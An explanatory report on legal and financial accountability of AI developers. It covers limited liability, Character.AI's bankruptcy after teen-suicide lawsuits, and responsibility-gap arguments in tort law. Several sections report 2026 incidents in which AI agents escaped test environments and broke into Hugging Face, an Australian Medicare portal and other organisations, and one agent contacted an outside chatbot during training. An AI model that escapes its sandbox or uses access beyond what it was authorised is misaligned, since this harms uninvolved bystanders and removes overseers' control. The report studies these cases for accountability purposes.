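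Victims abroad may also have to sue in the developer's own country, or win at home and then persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Victims sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York, but in 1986 the judge sent the case to India. The Indian government had claimed more than $3 billion, and in 1989 it settled for $470 million. An AI developer can serve customers in a country where it has no plant, office or bank account for a court to seize. This is probably a greater problem for victims in poor countries, because the largest developers have offices and revenue in most rich ones.

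Timing also helps decision-makers avoid the cost. Executives and employees collect salaries and bonuses, and often sell shares, while a product is doing well. The harm may take years to appear, and the lawsuits take several more. By then much of the money has left the company, and victims usually can't recover it. Some decision-makers can also sell shares without giving up voting control. Anthropic's founders, for example, could sell their ordinary shares, and so have less to lose, while keeping the votes attached to their Class F share.

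### Do reputation and personal danger make up for it?

Fear of losing customers could make a company careful about hurting people even when no court could collect the damages. But a bad reputation can't cost a company more than it is worth, and the $1,000 billion in the example already includes the company's entire value. Reputation is a good reason to count a developer's market value instead of its cash when working out what it can lose, but it doesn't add to that total.

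Reputation also protects customers better than bystanders. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied American companies that had broken environmental laws. The companies' shares fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, so customers and suppliers apparently did little to punish them further. Pollution mostly hurts people who never bought anything from the polluter, and who therefore can't take their business elsewhere. A hospital would be in the same position if an AI agent broke into its network and it had never been a customer of the agent's developer.

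AI developers may also partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, some of the reputational damage from a developer's mistake falls on its competitors, which gives all developers less reason to be careful than if customers judged each company separately.

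Personal danger is a stronger deterrent, because if advanced AI killed everyone, it would kill the people who built it. Some of these people take the possibility seriously. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Yet development continued, so believing that AI might kill them evidently isn't enough to make most people in the industry stop.

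A founder who risks everyone's life, including his own, may be acting rationally from his own point of view. He may give most weight to his own life, expect enormous wealth or medical progress if things go well, and think his rivals will build the same systems whatever he does. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if he continues and 9.9% if he stops. Stopping would remove only a hundredth of the danger to him, and he might lose his company. An airline captain's survival depends much more on his own decisions. The founder's reasoning could explain why some AI leaders ask for industry-wide rules but refuse to slow down alone.

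Personal exposure also gives decision-makers no reason to prevent smaller disasters that wouldn't harm them. An attack that shut down another country's hospitals for a month could kill thousands of people without hurting anyone at the company that built the model.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Shavell derived his result from assumptions about how companies behave. Other economists have tested it in industries where injuries are common enough to measure, and found that companies do respond to limits on what they can lose.

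In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined whether American companies moved dangerous work into small firms that couldn't pay large claims. They compared industries in 1967 and 1980. Between those years, courts became more willing to award damages for diseases that appear years after exposure. Industries that exposed workers to more carcinogens gained more small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%. The evidence is suggestive, but hazardous industries could have gained small firms for other reasons, such as lighter regulation of small employers or a general move towards subcontracting.

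A corporate group can put a polluting factory into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, so that claimants can usually reach only the subsidiary's assets. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, tests whether this protection increases pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision gave parents new protection in parts of the country where courts had been stricter with them, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the two groups before and after the decision and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. Production at the factories didn't increase, but the companies seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution.

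The 5% to 9% rise in emissions is modest. The subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose and environmental regulations to obey, which may explain why emissions didn't rise further. The study is good evidence that lower liability makes companies less careful, but not that they stop caring about safety altogether.

Texas made it harder for oil producers to escape the cost of cleaning up their wells. Producers there must plug wells they no longer use, so that oil and salt water don't leak into the groundwater. A small producer could avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which is a guarantee that a third party will pay if the producer doesn't. Using state records, Judson Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that about 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately,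 mostly small ones with poor environmental records. The small firms that stayed produced somewhat less oil and did much less environmental damage. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production.

A bond requirement can also exclude people who would have been careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes this point about financial requirements in general, and adds that compulsory insurance can weaken a company's motive for care if insurers can't see how careful it is. In Texas, the loss from excluding producers seems to have been small. Boomhower found that the oil no longer produced was expensive to extract and would have been worth little more than it cost society.

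None of these industries is much like frontier AI. Regulators could recognize a leaking well and knew roughly what it cost to plug one, so someone could set the size of a bond and a guarantor could price it. Nobody can yet do that for a trillion-dollar accident. But the results make it hard to argue that managers' consciences or fear of bad publicity are enough by themselves, because oil producers and chemical companies had those too.

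### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later. In 2024 Google hired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

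Later that year a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had fallen in love with one of Character.AI's chatbots, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2025. Families in other states also sued. Early in 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several cases in Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

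On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. It blamed legal costs, among other things, but the business was already weak. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

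The Character.AI case illustrates how little may be left when victims try to collect. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint. But the case is weak evidence that lawsuits destroy AI companies, and it doesn't prove that Character.AI neglected safety because it had little to lose. The company did add protections for children, and in 2025 it stopped teenagers from chatting with its bots, but by then families had already sued.

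Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave. Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney offered the company $20 million for a licence to its technology, so the employees would receive nine times as much as the company and its creditors. The people who knew how to run the product had become worth more than the business that owed compensation, though they will have to work for that money and creditors have no right to someone's future salary.

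State attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). They also feared that children's private conversations would go to the highest bidder. The judge let the sale process continue but didn't approve terms that would have released Disney and the former employees from legal claims. Someone may still be able to pursue those claims separately.

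An affiliate of the investment firm Octave made an opening offer of $10 million for the app itself, according to Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*. On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new Octave-backed company, had won with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million including other benefits. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge must still approve both this sale and Disney's licence, and has scheduled a hearing for 7 December. The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. The company may have other assets, but bankruptcy costs will reduce what creditors get.

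CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI had reached preliminary settlements with five families. In mid-October the settlements were still not final or paid, and the amounts had not been disclosed, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters. A bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against the company and leave the families waiting with its other creditors.

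The five families may do better against defendants with more money. The bankruptcy doesn't automatically end claims against Google, which is a party to the settlements and can easily afford to pay. The founders could also be held liable, because the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas personally in the state's own case against the company. But a family whose child had used a chatbot from a start-up without a rich partner could have sued only the start-up. In early December it was still unclear when the five families would be paid, or how much of the money would come from Character.AI.

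## What happened to the companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026?

In 2026, several developers' AI agents broke into organisations that had no part in the agents' work, unlike the families who sued Character.AI, whose children had used its chatbots. An agent is a model that can use software and carry out long tasks by itself. Nobody at the organisations had agreed to take the risk, so the break-ins are a good test of whether bystanders, courts or officials can make a developer answer for its decisions.

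The best-known case happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models, mainly an unreleased research model, could hack with reduced safeguards. Hundreds of agents escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to tests like the one they were taking.

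A month earlier, another internal OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

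Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A contractor's tests also revealed cases involving Google and Meta. Meta has acknowledged that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

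| Case | Who discovered it | Delay before others knew | Who has investigated | Payment or order by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Public: 3 days after the attack ended. OpenAI took responsibility 5 days later | Both companies, outside researchers, several American states, the Federal Trade Commission, a US senator | None known |
| OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI, in a later review | Victim: 83 days. Public: about three months | OpenAI, Australian agencies, a parliamentary committee | None |
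| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic | Victims: unclear. Public: three to four months for a breach in April | Anthropic, outside researchers, the Federal Trade Commission | None known |
| Google and Meta | A contractor, during tests | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

### What the companies explained, and when

OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out, drawing on a talk it gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. It realised that its own agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

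The Medicare case suggests how long it can take for a victim to be told about a break-in it hasn't noticed. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days. The total delay was 83 days, or 84 counting from 18 June, the date in California when the agent got in. OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done for the first 54 days, but the 29 days after that are harder to excuse.

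OpenAI sent the email to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The government was slow too, though its delay was much shorter than OpenAI's.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the July attack. It admitted that it had missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach first appeared that month. OpenAI concluded that it had failed as much at alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends) as at security. A company that only wanted to protect itself in court would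 probably not have published those admissions.

OpenAI also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI (2026) had announced their involvement by 29 July, before at least one of the official demands for information. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had asked them to study only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded most of the two months in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem and stopped it.

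California alleges a larger omission. It says that by mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told state investigators about more than 80. If those figures are right, OpenAI has publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, since an agent can escape its limits without successfully attacking anyone, but only OpenAI knows whether they were.

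The companies therefore explained their conduct, the first step of accountability, largely by choice. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the Australian case, notes that companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents. Some places already require certain reports by law, but those laws didn't make OpenAI tell Australia any sooner.

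### Who has questioned them

OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the Medicare breach, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. He conceded that the company's initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went onto the internet without permission, and that it would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

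The committee would have struggled to force an American executive to attend, so this questioning depended partly on OpenAI's goodwill. It led to recommendations six days later, when the committee advised the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that the committee wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

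The Australian government examined its own part less openly. Albanese's department ran a rapid review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which had overlooked the email. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The nine-day delay became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it.

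In the United States, states acted first. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, in August. It covered any unauthorised access by the company's agents in July, whether or not the target was Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

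The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The agency planned to formally demand information from the companies and seek testimony from their top executives. It also wanted to hear from researchers at METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both used to evaluate incidents, according to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*. That could help make up for the narrow scope of METR's published review, because the FTC can ask about things that OpenAI didn't hire METR to study.

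However, the FTC is conducting its inquiry in private. At the start of October, it hadn't said whether it had found any violations or what it might do about them (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). An inquiry like this can end without the public learning what the executives said.

California had the most trouble getting answers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company had sent public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt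 constructively with his office.

A company can respond to a subpoena by sending very little and waiting for a judge to order more, which may take months, even though a subpoena is supposed to remove its choice about what to explain. Compulsory questioning did get OpenAI to admit to California that it had lost control more than 80 times. The company might never have volunteered that number, even if Bonta is right that it held back the rest of the information.

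AI companies are likely to face more questions in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have signalled that they will examine how these companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Why nobody has given a verdict

Three lawsuits ask courts to judge OpenAI's conduct, and none appears to have produced a ruling on it by early December.

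Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. On 28 September it cited the break-ins when it asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before the trial. Most of its requests concern children and how OpenAI markets the chatbot. But it also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the request.

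A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in California the next day over the Hugging Face attack. The group claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Bonta filed the state's own suit on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. He says that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that the attack was foreseeable because the company was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

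Bonta also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person intervened. If a court accepts this account, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the July attack was a one-off from which it promptly learned.

Less than five months had passed since the attack, and large cases often take years, so the lack of a verdict doesn't prove that the courts have failed. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. The complaint is reasonable, since none of these three suits names Anthropic, Google or Meta. OpenAI's agents did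 more than theirs, as far as anyone knows, which may justify the difference. But if prosecutors mainly sue the developer they know most about, the others may decide to publish less.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the country was extremely concerned and criticised the company's delay, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. He also described the incident as minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent hadn't broken any current law and that OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences.

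No Australian court tested that view of the law or examined what OpenAI had done. The federal police told the committee that they hadn't begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government owned the portal and could have made a report, but chose not to. It may have thought a case over non-sensitive statistics wasn't worth pursuing, or that prosecutors couldn't prove anyone had intended the break-in.

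### What the companies have lost

The companies' most costly responses so far seem to have been voluntary. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 25 September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Days later it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

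Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses while calling for tighter controls on the industry.

These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view of competition, that no developer can slow down alone. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. But by late September it also faced state investigations, a Senate inquiry and an angry Australian government, and it may have expected worse if it carried on as before. If this pressure led OpenAI to slow down, that would still be evidence that accountability can work.

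Unlike a penalty, a pause ends when the company chooses. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Three days later, Florida asked the court to make new development depend on someone else's approval. The pause and the court order could both stop the same training run, but only the order would keep it stopped if OpenAI changed its mind.

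The money at stake in California is difficult to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI reportedly expects to lose money at a rate of about $400,000 every four minutes until 2030. The court could instead count each misleading statement that reached a customer as a violation. A million violations by each defendant would bring the total to $5 billion.

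Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Complying with such an order might cost the company more than any fine. Civil penalties would go to public funds, so even large ones wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

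Anthropic has faced fewer consequences. It disclosed its breaches, answered questions in Sydney and came under FTC investigation, but no forum is known to have judged or penalised it over the breaches. The organisations its models entered may have private claims, and some could have settled quietly.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. It intends to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and to require companies to report incidents within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. OpenAI wrote 29 days after it recorded the breach, and such protection might have persuaded it to write sooner. Officials are also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

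## Who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm?

Hacking is generally a crime only when a person intends it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face or Medicare. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned of "victims without perpetrators" in the article The Indian Express carried in October. Civil courts can order a company to pay without proof of intent, but they usually require proof that somebody did something wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody has done wrong when a machine does something no one predicted.

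### Is anyone to blame?

In 2004, Andreas Matthias published the best-known argument for a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. Makers of ordinary machines meet both conditions because they decide the rules the machines follow. But a learning machine changes its rules as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control its behavior well enough to be responsible if it hurts someone. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

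Even if everyone involved could predict what an AI system would do, responsibility would still be hard to assign when many people contributed to a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that each official should answer for their own contribution unless ignorance or compulsion excused it, and that officials are not excused because somebody else would have done the same. His argument counts against AI developers who say their rivals would have released a similar model anyway.

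Somebody usually gets blamed, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has observed that it tends to be the nearest human operator, however little control that person had. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised her, but found that Uber's poor safety practices had contributed to the crash. In the hospital case, the nearest human is the warehouse employee who asked about late deliveries.

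Developers make their choices long before the machine acts, whereas Matthias looked for blame at the moment it acts. A company that builds a system it can't predict and connects it to other people's networks has chosen to put those people at risk. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) gives a technical version of this reply. Before any machine-learning system learns anything, a person has to choose the objective it will pursue. Other people choose its training data, customers and safeguards, and someone decides whether to keep monitoring it after release.

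Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The maker of a fair die knows the possible results and their odds, but not which number will come up. A language model has far more possible outputs, and its developer shaped their odds through training. The developer is responsible for a particular sentence or hack, even one it didn't foresee, if harm of that kind was a foreseeable result of the design.

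He overstates the case when he describes this as an unbroken chain of human intention. Engineers who train a model to predict the next word have no intentions about a hospital's records. If they are to blame, it is because they knew or should have known about a danger and went ahead without enough precautions. That is ordinary carelessness, and people can be careless even with something unpredictable, such as a dog.

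This reply leaves some harms for which nobody is to blame. A developer might test its model thoroughly and still see it cause a kind of damage that no one had reason to expect. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) notes that the philosopher Peter Königs has questioned whether such gaps are a problem. He has a point, since people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and the law can still decide who pays for them.

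Deciding who should pay is harder when an AI agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests treating the agent like a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. This would help victims only if the agent had money worth seizing. It could also tempt companies to give risky work to agents with almost no assets, as some already do with subsidiaries.

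### Has anyone proved that accountability is impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that, for some groups of people and AI agents, no fair division of responsibility exists. They set four conditions for a fair division:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
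- At least one share is big enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

They then consider a loop in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another. For each AI agent in the loop, they multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the smallest result Λ. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares can't add up to more than

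n × (1 − Λ)

The shares of responsibility add up to less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the loop. In a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 90%, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, but the second condition is very hard to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and kills him. Under this condition, the man would bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, because he could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, and no court would agree. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone owes that person full compensation, even if the chance of hitting anyone was only 1%.

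The model also leaves out the decision to build and release the AI agents, the decision that matters most in the reply to Matthias. Only members of the loop, including the agents themselves, can bear a share, so a developer that built and released the agents before the loop began bears none.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. Courts already do something similar under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several wrongdoers who together caused a harm that can't be divided.

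None of the paper's three main examples is beyond its threshold of two-thirds. An imagined medical system scores 0.175, an imagined trading system scores 0.621, and a legislature that uses AI to draft policies has no loop. The paper also tests whether its formulas are consistent with each other, using 3,000 systems that are all simulated. The result does support some sensible design advice, since people will find it harder to predict AI agents that adapt to their supervisors' reactions. But that seems a good reason to hold the company that set up such a loop responsible.

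### What a victim has to prove

Each American state has its own tort law, but the elements of a negligence claim are much the same in all of them. Suppose the patient who received the wrong drug sues the developer.

The patient must show that the developer owed a duty of care, which is probably the easiest part. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that this duty already applies to frontier developers. A duty is less certain when a criminal misuses the model. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society. Courts in different states could disagree about AI developers in the same way.

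Breach means the developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. By that test, a developer that refuses to spend $3 billion to prevent $5 billion of expected harm is negligent. But the patient has to identify the missing precaution, and the developer holds the evidence. Hilbert points out that even with full access, an expert may be unable to trace a harmful output to one design choice in a model with billions of parameters.

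If most developers run a certain safety test and one doesn't, a court will usually treat the omission as strong evidence of carelessness. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A judge could likewise find that all frontier developers test too little, but would need considerable confidence to say so about such a technical subject.

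The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm, not every step that led to it. Calo thinks this could be hard to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to enter a stranger's server. Published warnings about misuse, like those in Anthropic's filing, weaken the same defence when a criminal uses a model. However, van der Merwe and colleagues note that foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

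Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The patient must show that the injury wouldn't have happened if the developer had been careful. The developer can argue that the hospital left an old password active, that the software firm gave the assistant too much freedom, and that a nurse should have asked about allergies. None of these points necessarily excuses the developer, because an injury can have several legal causes, but its lawyers can use each one to dispute causation.

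Hilbert proposes that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts presume it was defective unless the company proves that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For harms with several contributors, he points to American pollution law, which can make each company prove that its share of a clean-up bill should be smaller. Both ideas put the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence, but they would also make some careful companies pay because they couldn't prove they had been careful.

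Finally, the patient has to prove damages, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. This is straightforward for a lasting injury but much harder for someone who says that AI-generated lies swayed an election, because no individual has suffered a loss that a court can measure. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for a disaster because they consider an enormous or indefinite bill unfair.

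Because most injury suits settle, courts issue few rulings on what care developers must take. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore regard lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. They still see advantages in lawsuits, because a court can judge each case on its facts after the harm has happened, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency.

### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

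Instead of proving that the company acted negligently, the patient could bring a product liability claim based on a defect in the product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities traditionally covers things like storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show about the developer | It failed to take reasonable care | Its product had a defect in manufacture, design or warnings | Its activity was unusually dangerous even with reasonable care |
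| Can the developer escape by having been careful? | Yes | Not for a manufacturing defect, but often for design and warnings | No |
| Main difficulty with AI | Showing what a careful developer would have done | Courts disagree about whether software is a product | Courts rarely add new activities |

In many states, product liability is only partly strict. Someone who claims that a product was badly designed usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For an AI model, this raises many of the same technical arguments as a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most courts that had considered the question didn't treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

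The rule for abnormally dangerous activities would spare the victim those arguments. To decide whether it applies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an agent that can carry out cyberattacks by itself is plainly dangerous. But models are useful to hundreds of millions of people, and better testing would presumably prevent some of the harm. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to makers of dangerous things that have left their control, but this wouldn't help a developer whose agents escaped during its own tests. Hugging Face therefore has a better argument under this rule than the patient would, although no American court is known to have applied it to an AI model.

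### Can a developer say that its product is speech?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a company can't easily say that somebody else wrote them. Courts have also begun to limit the defence for older products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not design features such as those that keep people scrolling. A jury then awarded damages against Meta and Google.

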